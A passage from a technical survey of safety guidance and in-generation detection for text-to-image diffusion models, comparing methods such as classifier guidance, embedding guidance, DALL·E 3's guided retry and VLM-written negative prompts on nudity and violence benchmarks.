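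*ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a classifier that takes noisy latents directly as input. At each step, the method maps how much each part of the latent contributes to the nudity score. If the average contribution exceeds a threshold, the sampler pushes strongly on the parts that contribute most and weakly on the rest. The threshold is low enough that 90 percent of the training examples would exceed it if scores followed the bell curve that the method assumes.

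Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, classified the generated images. On Ring-A-Bell, the share of fully nude images fell from 74.7 to 8.9 percent, compared with 30.4 percent when the push was uniform and applied at every step. On MMA-Diffusion, the share fell only from 76.8 to 40.7 percent. SAFREE alone reduced it to 20.2 percent, and the two methods together reduced it to 16.8 percent. Kil and colleagues report a success rate of 83.5 percent on Ring-A-Bell, but they count partly nude images as successes, and these made up more than half of the total successes. The rate would be much lower under a policy that also prohibits partial nudity.

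The main drawback is the need to train a classifier, and one that reads latents works only with generators that share its latent space. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier researchers had to retrain CLIP from scratch on noisy images, at great expense. Very noisy examples are also hard to learn from. According to *FlowGuard* (2026), a classifier that is trained on them first may learn unstable artifacts instead of the features of unsafe content.

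### Scoring the predicted clean image

Bansal and colleagues changed the classifier's input instead. At each step, their method predicts the clean image, decodes the prediction if the generator works on latents, and passes it to an ordinary classifier. It then backpropagates the gradient through the decoder and the diffusion network to the noisy image. The method works with any differentiable classifier without retraining it.

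This method is weak because the classifier scores one blurry prediction in place of the many pictures the noisy image could become. In the earlier example of a noisy image that is equally likely to become a clothed walker or a nude figure, the correct probability of safety is 0.52, but the classifier's score for a blend of the two pictures could be well above or below that. Na and colleagues show that the error is at most the classifier's steepest rate of change multiplied by the average distance between the possible pictures and their mean. The bound therefore shrinks as the noise is removed and is loosest in the early steps, when composition forms.

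A clean-image classifier can do better than a noise-aware one early in the run. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) compared the calibration of the two kinds, meaning how closely their predicted probabilities matched how often they were right. At high noise levels, an off-the-shelf classifier was better calibrated on predicted clean images than one fine-tuned for guidance. The fine-tuned classifier was preferable near the end, so the paper also tested switching from the off-the-shelf classifier to the fine-tuned one during the run.

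Bansal and colleagues often found artifacts in their images, and weakening the guidance did not reliably remove them. To address this, they added noise after each step and repeated the step several times before moving on, which gave the generator a chance to correct the artifacts. With CLIP as the classifier, they ran each step eight times.

Yoon, Myoung and colleagues tested this repetition on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the prompt "A photo of a human", 23.7 percent of the model's images contained prominent lettering or showed only text. Five clean-image classifiers, trained on about 600 labels, reduced this to 3.9 percent, and repeating the steps reduced it to 1.2 percent.

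They also compared guidance with rejection. Human faces appeared in 68.6 percent of a generator's pictures of tench, a kind of fish, because people often pose with their catch. Guidance with a classifier trained on only 20 labelled images reduced the share to 17.8 percent. Rejection with the same classifier left 32.0 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 29.8 percent at 0.8, and discarded about three-quarters of the images. Rejection would have removed every face if the classifier had been perfect, but it keeps every image that a poor classifier wrongly passes. Guidance can keep raising the score beyond the threshold, which probably explains its advantage here.

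### Changing the image or changing the prompt

Na and colleagues built two safety methods on the predicted clean image. Both use a safety score $g$, which is higher for safer images. Safe Data Guidance changes the noisy image. It replaces the classifier term in Bayes' rule with the score of the predicted clean image:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid c) + \rho\,\nabla_{x_t}\log g\bigl(\hat x_0(x_t,c)\bigr)$$

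The derivation sets the scale $\rho$ to 1, but the experiments adjust it. Safe Text Embedding Guidance leaves the noisy image alone and changes the vectors that represent the prompt:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_{c}\,g\bigl(\hat x_0(x_t,c)\bigr)$$

The diffusion network then predicts the noise using the changed vectors, which also carry over to later steps. This edit depends on the image being generated, unlike SAFREE's edit to the prompt's vectors.

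For a small $\rho$, Na and colleagues prove that changing the prompt has nearly the same effect as adding this term to the score:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\Bigl\{\rho\,\nabla_c\,g_t(x_t,c)^{\top}\,\nabla_c\log p_t(x_t\mid c)\Bigr\}$$

Here $g_t$ is the expected safety score of the finished image. The expression in braces is large when the change that makes the prompt safer also makes the current noisy image more probable under that prompt. The guidance therefore depends on both the generator and the classifier, and it favours safe images that the generator could plausibly produce from a similar prompt.

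### A score with the right order and the wrong shape

Safe Data Guidance assumes that $g$ is proportional to the probability of safety. A filter only needs a score that ranks images correctly, since a suitable threshold will then separate safe images from unsafe ones. Na and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show why correct ranking isn't enough for steering.

The prompt in this example is the point (1, 0), and the generator produces points in a bell curve around it with variance 1. The probability of safety is proportional to $e^{-\|x-\mu\|^2/2}$, where the safe centre $\mu$ is (1, 2). The two centres differ only in height, $y$. Multiplying the two curves along the line between them gives an exponent of

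$$-\tfrac12\bigl[y^2+(y-2)^2\bigr] = -(y-1)^2-1$$

The correct safe distribution is therefore a bell curve centred at (1, 1) with variance ½. Safe Data Guidance reached the correct region when it used the true safety function.

The researchers then replaced the function with $e^{-\|x-\mu\|^4/2}$. Points closer to the safe centre still score higher, so the ranking is unchanged. But the push is the gradient of the logarithm, and its strength changes considerably:

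| Distance from the safe centre | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push from the true function | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Push from the distorted function | 16 | 2 | 0.25 |

The push is eight times too strong at the prompt's centre. Even if a sampler followed the distorted function exactly, its most probable point would be too high, at about (1, 1.16), and the variance along the line near that point would be about 0.2. The samples from Safe Data Guidance were indeed further from the correct distribution than before.

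Embedding guidance was less sensitive to the distortion, but this example favours it. The prompt here is the centre of the generator's bell curve, so changing it shifts the whole curve without deforming it. In a real generator, changing the prompt can alter the picture in many unintended ways.

Real safety scores have arbitrary shapes. For nudity, Na and colleagues add up NudeNet's confidence scores, and for violence they use the image's CLIP similarity to the phrase "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". Neither score is a probability, and the scale for Safe Data Guidance had to be chosen separately for each task, from about 1 for nudity to 200 for Van Gogh's style and 2,000 for the illustrator Kelly McKernan's.

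### Results for embedding guidance

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows Na and colleagues' results for 3,000 images generated from harmless COCO captions, with each nudity safeguard switched on.

| Method | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.22 | 31.96 |
| Negative prompt | 24.83 | 31.01 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 24.32 | 31.29 |
| SAFREE | 28.39 | 30.27 |
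| Safe Data Guidance | 26.90 | 29.97 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | 22.00 | 31.14 |

The gap between the last two rows agrees with the two-dimensional example, since both methods used the same NudeNet score. Embedding guidance has a better FID than the unmodified generator, but a gain of 1.22 on 3,000 images is weak evidence that the safeguard improves quality. Its CLIP score is lower than the unmodified generator's, so its images match their captions slightly less well.

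For violence, the researchers applied embedding guidance to newer generators in the Ring-A-Bell test described earlier. The table shows the results without guidance and with guidance at its strongest setting. LCM is a fast generator that needs only four steps. The FIDs were calculated from 1,000 images.

| Generator | Defense success rate | Prior preservation | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
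| FLUX | 11% → 70% | 0.60 | 56.58 → 57.77 | 32.67 → 32.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% → 68% | 0.57 | 53.70 → 54.91 | 33.44 → 32.93 |
| SDXL | 4% → 77% | 0.80 | 48.97 → 49.44 | 33.80 → 33.02 |
| LCM | 2% → 80% | 0.48 | 60.87 → 62.32 | 30.19 → 29.23 |

The method works on quite different architectures with little effect on harmless images, but between 20 and 32 percent of the adversarial prompts still produced violent pictures. Its success also depends heavily on the CLIP similarity above which the sampler acts. On FLUX, lowering this threshold from 0.20 to 0.16 raised the defense success rate from 28 to 70 percent. An operator would have to find the right value within this narrow range for every new kind of content.

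In the artist-style test, both methods reduced GPT-4o's recognition rate for Van Gogh pictures from 100 to 30 percent. Embedding guidance did better on Kelly McKernan, with a rate of 10 percent compared with 30, but the test used 20 prompts per artist, so the difference is four pictures if each prompt gave one image.

### The cost of gradients

Computing a gradient requires running the diffusion network, the decoder and the classifier, keeping their intermediate results in memory, and then working backwards through all three. Na and colleagues measured the computing resources needed for batches of four images and reported them alongside results for nudity. The settings for embedding guidance differ in strength and in how often the sampler updates the prompt.

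| Method | Seconds per batch | Memory | Defense success rate | Prior preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 8.2 GB | 8% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.7 | 13.5 GB | 76% | 0.65 |
| SAFREE | 23.2 | 13.6 GB | 36% | 0.73 |
| Embedding guidance, fewest updates | 23.9 | 45.4 GB | 79% | 0.90 |
| Embedding guidance, more updates | 30.4 | 45.4 GB | 88% | 0.84 |
| Embedding guidance, most updates | 50.8 | 45.4 GB | 92% | 0.84 |

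(The paper labels the varying setting as the threshold for acting. A higher threshold should reduce the number of updates, yet the time rises, so the label probably refers to the share of steps with updates.)

With few updates, embedding guidance takes about as long as SAFREE and defends far better, but it needs more than three times the memory. The number of updates doesn't affect memory use, because computing a single gradient sets the peak. Half precision reduced memory to 22.8 GB and time to between 14.0 and 35.0 seconds, with almost no loss of safety. The other methods were timed only at full precision, so we can't conclude from the 14.0 seconds that the safeguard adds no time.

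These nudity tests used NudeNet both to compute the gradient and to evaluate the images. With a different detector for evaluation, embedding guidance still did better than the other methods at similar levels of prior preservation.

### External harm densities

A sampler can avoid most of this cost by leaving the diffusion network out of the gradient. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, adjust the predicted clean latent directly:

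$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0 - \gamma\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}\log p_h(\hat x_0)\quad\text{if } p_h(\hat x_0)\ge\eta$$

Here $p_h$ is a harm density, meant to be high for harmful images, and $\gamma$ is the strength. The gradient passes only through the classifier and the decoder, and the sampler uses the adjusted prediction in the next DDIM step. If the harm density is below the threshold $\eta$, sampling continues as normal.

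The harm density comes from outside the generator, so a regulator, for example, could supply its own classifier. The experiments use CLIP's similarity between the decoded image and a phrase such as "violence and nudity", which is not really a density. Its logarithm changes by only 0.22 between similarities of 0.20 and 0.25, compared with 2.2 for a classifier whose probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers chose a strength of 75 and a threshold of 0.23 by looking at sample images.

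The experiments tested three versions of the method on Stable Diffusion and compared them with ESD, which fine-tunes the generator to erase a concept. They used about 16,000 images generated from I2P prompts tagged for sexual content, violence or harassment.

| Method | Nudity (NudeNet) | Inappropriate (Q16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| ESD | 4.0% | 26.3% |
| "Violence and nudity" | 8.5% | 26.6% |
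| "Violence", "nudity", "NSFW", "harmful" | 5.3% | 27.9% |
| Concepts from Stable Diffusion's filter | 6.6% | 35.9% |

The version with four separate concepts steers away from whichever one matches best, and it reduced nudity by two-thirds. Its rate of 5.3 percent is higher than ESD's in the paper's table, although the text describes it as the lowest of all the models. This version had little effect on harmless COCO captions, where an automatic rating of visual appeal fell from 5.08 to 5.00, compared with a fall from 5.09 to 4.69 on the I2P prompts.

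The last row is more troubling because steering away from the filter's concepts, which are all sexual, increased inappropriate content overall. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that the guidance lowered image quality and that the damaged pictures looked disturbing. Q16 could also be reacting to the damage itself, but they did not test either explanation.

They added the threshold because the harm density may be unreliable for kinds of images the classifier has rarely seen. They concede that relying on a simple CLIP-based classifier to align a generator might seem naive, and recommend specialised classifiers, more advanced models and combinations of safeguards. They also point out that a knowledgeable user could switch the guidance off, and propose fine-tuning the generator to follow the corrected path.

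*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) uses a more advanced model, the vision-language model InternVL2-8B. The sampler gives it the predicted clean image and a yes-or-no question about whether the image contains revealing nudity or sexual content. The safety signal is the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer. The sampler steers the image only if "Yes" is more likely, and it reuses the noise prediction, so the gradient again does not pass through the diffusion network. A second version uses CLIP with 17 words for sexual content and, for comparison, the names of 100 everyday objects and creatures.

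NudeNet, which took no part in the steering, judged the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The middle columns show attack success rates.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 20.50 | 4.01 |
| CLIP | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 20.73 | 6.70 |
| Vision-language model | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 21.11 | 10.32 |

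The larger model gave better protection on all three sets but increased the running time to about two and a half times the original. So a vision-language model is slow but still usable for guidance, at least with a generator of this size.

The results on Stable Diffusion 3 were less favourable. The CLIP version reduced attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 62.0 to 21.5 percent, but FID on harmless captions rose from 29.04 to 56.26. Tan and colleagues describe this as a slight degradation, although the FID nearly doubled. They also report that steering sometimes adds fine, unnatural texture, and suggest that the sampler needs further constraints to stay on its normal path. In Na and colleagues' violence test, embedding guidance raised FID on the same generator by only about one point, possibly because it changes the image only through the generator's response to a prompt.

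## Judging an image before it is finished

A classifier that steers image generation has to score the image while it is still forming. A wrong score can spoil a harmless image or leave a forbidden one unchanged. Several research groups have measured how early a classifier can recognise forbidden content, mostly so that an operator can stop the run and save computation. Steering requires the same correct yes-or-no judgment as stopping, plus a direction in which to change the image and enough remaining steps for the change to take effect.

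Checking the prompt would be quicker, but the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, used SDXL to make ten images for each of 7,640 prompts about unsafe subjects. About 90 percent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 54 percent of the images were unsafe. In another test, they used a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step and "A dog is on the grass" for the rest. The finished picture still contained blood. This is a single example, but it suggests that some content is settled while the image still looks like noise.

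### Four signals

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe In-Generation Detection in *Seeing It Before It Happens*. At step 5 of 50, the method passes the generator's noise prediction to a small classifier. They trained this classifier on 1,400 captions from COCO and 1,400 prompts from I2P, the collection of real users' prompts used to test Safe Latent Diffusion.

At step 10, Wukong takes features from just before the diffusion network's last cross-attention layer. It reuses that layer's weights to match image patches to seven category names, such as "violence" and "sexual", instead of the words of the prompt. A small trained network then gives a probability for each category.

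Both methods need a separate detector for each generator. *FlowGuard* avoids this by turning every generator's latent into an ordinary image. The normal decoder is slow, so *FlowGuard* replaces it with a linear map that produces a rough 128 × 128 pixel image. It then filters out fine detail, which is mostly noise, and gives the result to one shared classifier at step 20. A new generator needs a new linear map but no new safety labels.

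*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CSTI, a method that uses the two network runs classifier-free guidance already performs, one with the prompt and one without. At steps 5, 10 and 15, CSTI subtracts the internal activations of the run without the prompt from those of the run with it. For each channel, it keeps the mean of the differences across the image and their root mean square, which measures their size regardless of sign. The mean alone can miss a response because positive and negative differences cancel. For example, differences of 2, −2, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0 but a root mean square of about 1.4. CSTI caught 94.5 percent of unsafe prompts with both statistics, 85.9 percent with the mean alone and 82.6 percent with the root mean square alone.

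A linear classifier makes the decision after step 15. It needs only 144 examples of the forbidden concept, 256 harmless ones, and no adversarial prompts. Fast generators that run without guidance have no second set of activations, so CSTI would need an extra network run to get one.

| Detector | Verdict at | Generators tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Generation Detection | 10% of the run | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 | 91% accuracy on I2P and COCO prompts (version 1.5) |
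| Wukong | 20% | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | 95% accuracy on its own test set, 86% on I2P, 92% on CoPro (SDXL) |
| CSTI | 30% | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, SDXL, Z-Image | 92–96% of unsafe prompts caught, with 5% false alarms |
| *FlowGuard* | 40% | Nine, including four absent from the classifier's training | 86–91% accuracy on familiar generators, 74–89% on unfamiliar ones |

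### What counts as a correct verdict

These results can't be ranked directly, because the detectors were tested on different tasks. Yang and colleagues counted every I2P prompt as unsafe and every COCO caption as safe, whatever the resulting picture showed. But Q16 or NudeNet flagged only 39 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from I2P prompts. On an equal mix of the two collections, a detector that flagged exactly those images would be only about 70 percent accurate under this labelling. In-Generation Detection's 91 percent accuracy therefore means that it also flags many prompts that lead to harmless pictures.

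The classifier's accuracy fell from 91 percent at step 5 to 81 percent at step 15, then recovered to 90 percent at step 50. A detector that relied on visible content should become more accurate as the image forms. The early noise prediction probably strongly reflects the prompt, and the classifier may partly be distinguishing the style of I2P prompts from that of photo captions.

CSTI is also designed to catch unsafe requests even when they don't produce an unsafe image. This may suit an operator who wants to refuse such requests, but it is less useful for steering, which depends on the posterior for the image being generated.

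Wukong and *FlowGuard* were tested against labels for the finished images, which is closer to what steering needs. Liu and colleagues found that 32 percent of the images SDXL generated from I2P prompts were unsafe, so a detector that passed every image would be right 68 percent of the time. Wukong's 86 percent accuracy is a real improvement on that, but a smaller one than it first appears. *FlowGuard* missed about 35 percent of unsafe images from two of the unfamiliar generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 13 to 15 percent from the other two, Qwen-Image and Z-Image.

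Some detectors handled unfamiliar prompts better than others. In-Generation Detection was 94 percent accurate on adversarial prompts, although its training included none. It was 90 percent accurate on prompts from the web forum 4chan and 93 percent accurate on prompts from the gallery Lexica. Liu and colleagues report that Wukong ranked a random unsafe image above a random safe one with a probability of 0.95 on their own test set, 0.92 on Ring-A-Bell and 0.83 on MMA-Diffusion. CSTI caught at least 90 percent of MMA-Diffusion prompts on four generators but only 78 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

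Li and colleagues also tested the two older detectors, with every method set to a 5 percent false alarm rate. In-Generation Detection caught 91 percent of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 76 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Wukong caught 84 and 78 percent. Both methods were designed for an older kind of network and had to be adapted for the newer generator, which may explain part of the decline.

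### False alarms and savings

When Yang and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95 percent of I2P prompts, In-Generation Detection also flagged 26 percent of ordinary photo captions. Li and colleagues set CSTI's threshold using 200 harmless prompts kept out of training. The detector stops a run only if at most 14 of those prompts scored as high as the run does. This should keep false alarms to 7.5 percent on average if new harmless prompts resemble those 200.

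In their tests, the combined detector had a false alarm rate of 4.2 percent, which was within the limit. Versions that used only step 5, 10 or 15 exceeded the limit, with rates of 15.9, 13.5 and 10.4 percent, so the harmless test prompts probably differed from the calibration prompts. Combining steps mainly reduced false alarms, since step 15 alone still caught 92.2 percent of unsafe prompts.

Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones are harder to classify. On 1,600 such prompts from the OVERT collection, CSTI raised false alarms on 5.3 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3 percent with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In-Generation Detection flagged about 16 percent on both, and Wukong flagged 20 and 18 percent. Li and colleagues first adapted all three detectors using 200 other OVERT prompts, so the rates could be higher without this step.

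Stopping at step 15 reduced the time per image by 61 to 72 percent across the five generators. On SDXL, Wukong takes about 1.9 seconds to classify an unfinished image, compared with more than 10 seconds to finish the image and check it. These savings apply only to runs that are stopped. If 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe requests stops 68 runs. Even if each stopped run saves 70 percent of its computation, total computation falls by less than 5 percent.

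The time and memory each check takes matter more for steering, because the sampler may need many checks. *FlowGuard*'s linear map cut decoding from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and kept memory below 500 MB, whereas the ordinary decoder needed about 3,100 MB for a single image. A linear map also has a constant gradient, so it could reduce the computation needed for classifier guidance, but *FlowGuard* uses it only for detection.

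### The timing problem

How early a detector works depends partly on its input. In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the noisy latent alone. Its accuracy in the first steps was close to 50 percent, no better than guessing. CSTI caught 88 percent of nudity prompts and 85 percent of violence prompts using only step 5. A noisy latent contains little information at that stage, but the activations CSTI uses already reflect the prompt.

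The *SafeRedir* experiments support this explanation. Averaged over all steps, detection on explicit prompts rose from 67 to 99 percent when the detector received the prompt as well as the latent. On MMA-Diffusion, where the prompts are misleadingly worded, detection rose only from 42 to 64 percent, and adding the step number raised it to 75 percent. Early classifications therefore seem to depend heavily on the prompt, while the image itself provides evidence later.

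Ordinary image classifiers did badly on *FlowGuard*'s rough pictures at step 20, and one of them, Falconsai, flagged every image. However, *FlowGuard* decodes the noisy latent, whereas classifier guidance usually scores the predicted clean image, which is clearer at the same step. *InGuard* (2026), a system from Alibaba, applies a trained detector to the predicted clean latent, and *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small probe in the same way. On five recent generators, *InGuard*'s detector classified images 44 to 50 percent of the way through the run, and its F1 score came within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of that of a classifier applied to finished images.

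That is early enough to save half the computation, but it may be too late to change the picture with a negative prompt. Ban and colleagues' recommended window for negative prompts corresponds to about 17 to 50 percent of the run, and in one of their examples, starting 37 percent of the way through was already too late. In-Generation Detection and Wukong would classify the image well before that point. CSTI would do so shortly before it, at 30 percent, and *FlowGuard* and *InGuard* would do so after it.

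This comparison is rough, because samplers can differ in how much noise remains at the same fraction of the run. But other kinds of steering, including repulsion from unsafe reference images, also work better when they start early. Velocity editing on an eight-step generator lost much of its effect without the first step, which covers 12.5 percent of the run. Only In-Generation Detection gives a result before that point, and the result mostly reflects the prompt.

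A sampler can apply weak guidance before the classifier is confident and strengthen it as evidence accumulates, as the posterior-based methods do. The operator can also stop the run and start again with a stronger safeguard. If the classifier flags the image 40 percent of the way through, the two attempts take as much computation as 1.4 full runs, compared with 2 if it checks only the finished image.

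### Detection on steered runs

The accuracy figures in the table come from runs without steering. Steering changes the noise predictions, features and latents that these detectors take as input, so they may not have the same accuracy on steered runs. CSTI leaves every run it accepts unchanged, and its classifier learned from the difference in activations between the user's prompt and the empty prompt. A negative prompt usually replaces the empty prompt in the second network run, so the classifier would instead receive the difference between the user's prompt and the unwanted text.

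*SafeRedir* combines detection with steering. When its detector flags a step, the system shifts the prompt's vectors towards a safer meaning and keeps the change for a fixed number of steps before checking again, which prevents the verdict from flipping back and forth. The detector was trained on latents from the original, unsteered model. Later checks also receive the user's original prompt, which looks just as unsafe after the picture has changed. Detectors found no nudity in 99.8 percent of the images made from explicit prompts, but this doesn't show that the later checks were accurate, because a system that kept steering whatever the checks found could get the same result.

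*InGuard* also checks some runs whose prompts it has already edited. Its main results give a safety rate of 98 to 99 percent for the whole system, including blocked requests, but don't separate the detector's accuracy on edited runs from its accuracy on unedited ones. Measuring accuracy on edited runs would require letting them finish even when the detector flags them, then comparing each verdict with an independent label for the final image.

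## Feeding a classifier's verdict back into generation

A feedback loop uses a classifier's verdict to change how the system generates an image or its replacement, whereas an ordinary filter only withholds the flagged image. The verdict can trigger a new attempt, set how strongly guidance steers the image, select the region or words to change, or supply the negative prompt. Each use needs different information from the classifier.

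| Use of the verdict | What the classifier has to return | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger a new attempt | Yes or no | After the image is finished |
| Set the strength of a push | A score | At intervals during sampling |
| Select what to change | A score for each region or word | Before, during or after sampling |
| Write the negative prompt | A description in words | At intervals during sampling |

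None of these uses requires a gradient, so an operator could build a loop around a commercial moderation service that returns only scores. A loop can also include a gradient, as DALL·E 3's did.

### DALL·E 3's second run

In October 2023, OpenAI described a loop in DALL·E 3 that tried again when an image was flagged. The company designed it for harmless requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic in a park, that occasionally produced suggestive pictures, especially of women.

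A classifier checked every finished image for what OpenAI calls racy content, meaning nudity or sexual content. If it found any, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag. This made the sampler use the same classifier to steer away from racy images, with an algorithm based on classifier guidance.

OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training images by running a text filter on their prompts, but the filter flagged some prompts that had produced safe pictures, so many labels were wrong. It then relabelled the images with a Microsoft image-scoring service, using a threshold chosen by checking 1,024 of them by hand. Images with only a small offensive area were still a problem, so OpenAI pasted racy images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones to make the classifier examine every part of a picture. It also pasted harmless images into the same places in other copies, so that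 the classifier could not use the pasting itself as a clue.

On 64 difficult images, many with small offensive regions, the original classifier caught one. The version trained on the pasted images caught 41, and scoring three crops of each image raised this to 50. On a different test set, the false alarm rate fell from 22.3 to 10.4 percent.

A false alarm does less harm in this loop than in a filter, because the user still gets a picture. With the classifier in the earlier example, which flagged 18 unsafe and 98 acceptable images out of 1,000, the system would regenerate 116 images and leave the other 884 unchanged. Total computation would rise by about 12 percent, or somewhat more because guided runs are slower.

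OpenAI reports that the launch version produced suggestive or borderline images for 0.7 percent of a set of prompts chosen to elicit them. It does not report the rate before the changes or any test of the second run on its own. The launch system also had prompt filters, blocklists and refusals by ChatGPT, any of which could have contributed to the result.

To show that steering helps, OpenAI would have to compare the guided second run with an unguided retry from fresh noise. Switching off the second run would not be a sufficient test either, because a prompt that produces a suggestive image one time in ten will usually give an acceptable one on a second attempt without guidance.

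OpenAI's later image systems rely on blocking. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into GPT-4o, a model that also handles text. With filters on prompts and finished images, 95.5 percent of results on OpenAI's safety test were not unsafe, and the system allowed 94.1 percent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the share of results that were not unsafe rose to 97.1 percent, but the share of acceptable requests allowed fell to 85.6 percent.

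OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks each request before generation and a safety reasoning model that checks the inputs and the finished image. Either model can block, but the card doesn't describe using a verdict to guide a second run. OpenAI described the same kind of blocking for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026.

On prompts designed to obtain forbidden images, one of the two 2.5 models produced a safe image 77.0 percent of the time. The system blocked 21.9 percent of the prompts and showed an unsafe image for 1.09 percent. For sexual prompts, it blocked 89.1 percent and produced a safe image for 10.4 percent. Because the prompts were chosen to break the rules, these results aren't comparable with DALL·E 3's 0.7 percent. OpenAI gives no reason for leaving out the guided run. A method written for a diffusion sampler may not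 have carried over to the newer models, or better filters may have made it unnecessary.

### Negative prompts written during the run

A classifier's yes-or-no verdict can trigger a new attempt, but it doesn't specify what the sampler should remove. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025) gets this information from a vision-language model. Its method, VL-DNP, pauses sampling at ten of 50 steps, decodes the predicted clean image, and prompts the vision-language model to list any inappropriate content in it. The list becomes the negative prompt until the next query. The sampler subtracts it as a separate term with its own scale, as in the second formula for negative prompts given earlier.

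The queries come at steps 45, 44, 43, 41, 38, 34, 29, 23, 16 and 8. If the numbering counts down, as is usual for diffusion samplers, the first query comes after five steps and six of the ten come within the first 16. This concentrates the queries while the composition is forming. The early predictions are blurred, but Chang and colleagues found that the vision-language model could already detect objects in them.

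The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision-language model and NudeNet as the judge. The table shows attack success rates, then results for 100 harmless COCO captions. CLIP scores are multiplied by 100 to match the earlier tables.

| Method | Guidance scale | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 96.0% | 69.7% | 31.2 | – |
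| VL-DNP | 7.5 | 49.5% | 49.7% | 31.0% | 31.2 | 8.0 |
| VL-DNP | 15 | 8.4% | 22.5% | 9.9% | 31.1 | 12.9 |
| VL-DNP | 20 | 1.1% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 31.1 | 15.3 |
| VL-DNP | 25 | 3.2% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 31.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 7.5 | 20.0% | 29.8% | 20.4% | 31.3 | 107.3 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 15 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 29.6 | 136.1 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 20 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 27.7 | 152.5 |
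| SAFREE | – | 45.3% | 37.7% | 22.5% | 31.5 | 104.3 |

At the same scale, the fixed prompt is almost always safer. On P4D at a scale of 15, 5.3 percent of attacks succeed against the fixed prompt, compared with 22.5 percent against VL-DNP. But the fixed prompt lowers the CLIP score to 29.6, while VL-DNP keeps it at 31.1.

Chang and colleagues' table does not support their claim that, for SAFREE and for every setting of the fixed prompt, some setting of VL-DNP is at least as good on both attack success and CLIP score and better on one. SAFREE and the fixed prompt at 7.5 both have higher CLIP scores than any VL-DNP setting. The fixed prompt also has lower attack success than any VL-DNP setting on all three prompt sets at 15, and on P4D and UnlearnDiff at 20.

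The claim holds only for the fixed negative prompt at scale 20 on Ring-A-Bell. VL-DNP at the same scale has a lower attack success rate, 1.1 percent compared with 2.5 percent for the fixed prompt, and a better CLIP score. Even this case is doubtful, because the 2.5 percent figure may be a misprint. It does not correspond to a whole number of images out of 95, while all the other Ring-A-Bell rates do.

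A weaker claim is reasonable. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in CLIP score on 100 captions are probably noise, so VL-DNP at 20 matches the fixed prompt at 7.5 on harmless captions and has much lower attack success. VL-DNP is the better choice for an operator who wants harmless images to follow their captions as well as before, while the strong fixed prompt is better for one who wants the fewest unsafe images and can accept a lower CLIP score.

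The large gap in FID does not measure picture quality. Chang and colleagues leave the value for the unmodified generator blank, so they probably used its images as the reference. If the reference were real photographs, a value of 8.0 on 100 images would be hard to explain, since the generators in an earlier test scored about 50 on 1,000. The scores therefore suggest that VL-DNP leaves most harmless pictures nearly unchanged, while the fixed prompt changes nearly all of them.

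A changed picture can still be good, and at a scale of 7.5 the fixed prompt's CLIP score did not fall. FID is also unreliable for samples this small, because it usually compares the averages and spread of 2,048 visual features, and 100 images are far too few to estimate how that many features vary together.

Generating an image took 8.0 seconds without a safeguard, 12.0 with the fixed prompt and 29.7 with VL-DNP, so each query added nearly two seconds. In the time VL-DNP takes, an operator could generate three ordinary images and keep one that passes a filter. Assuming independent attempts and an accurate filter, a prompt that produces unsafe images 96 percent of the time, as the P4D prompts do on average, will fail all three attempts about 88 percent of the time, and VL-DNP is far better. At a failure rate of 10 percent, all three attempts will fail only once in 1,000 cases. VL-DNP's extra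 time is therefore most worthwhile for prompts that nearly always produce unsafe images.

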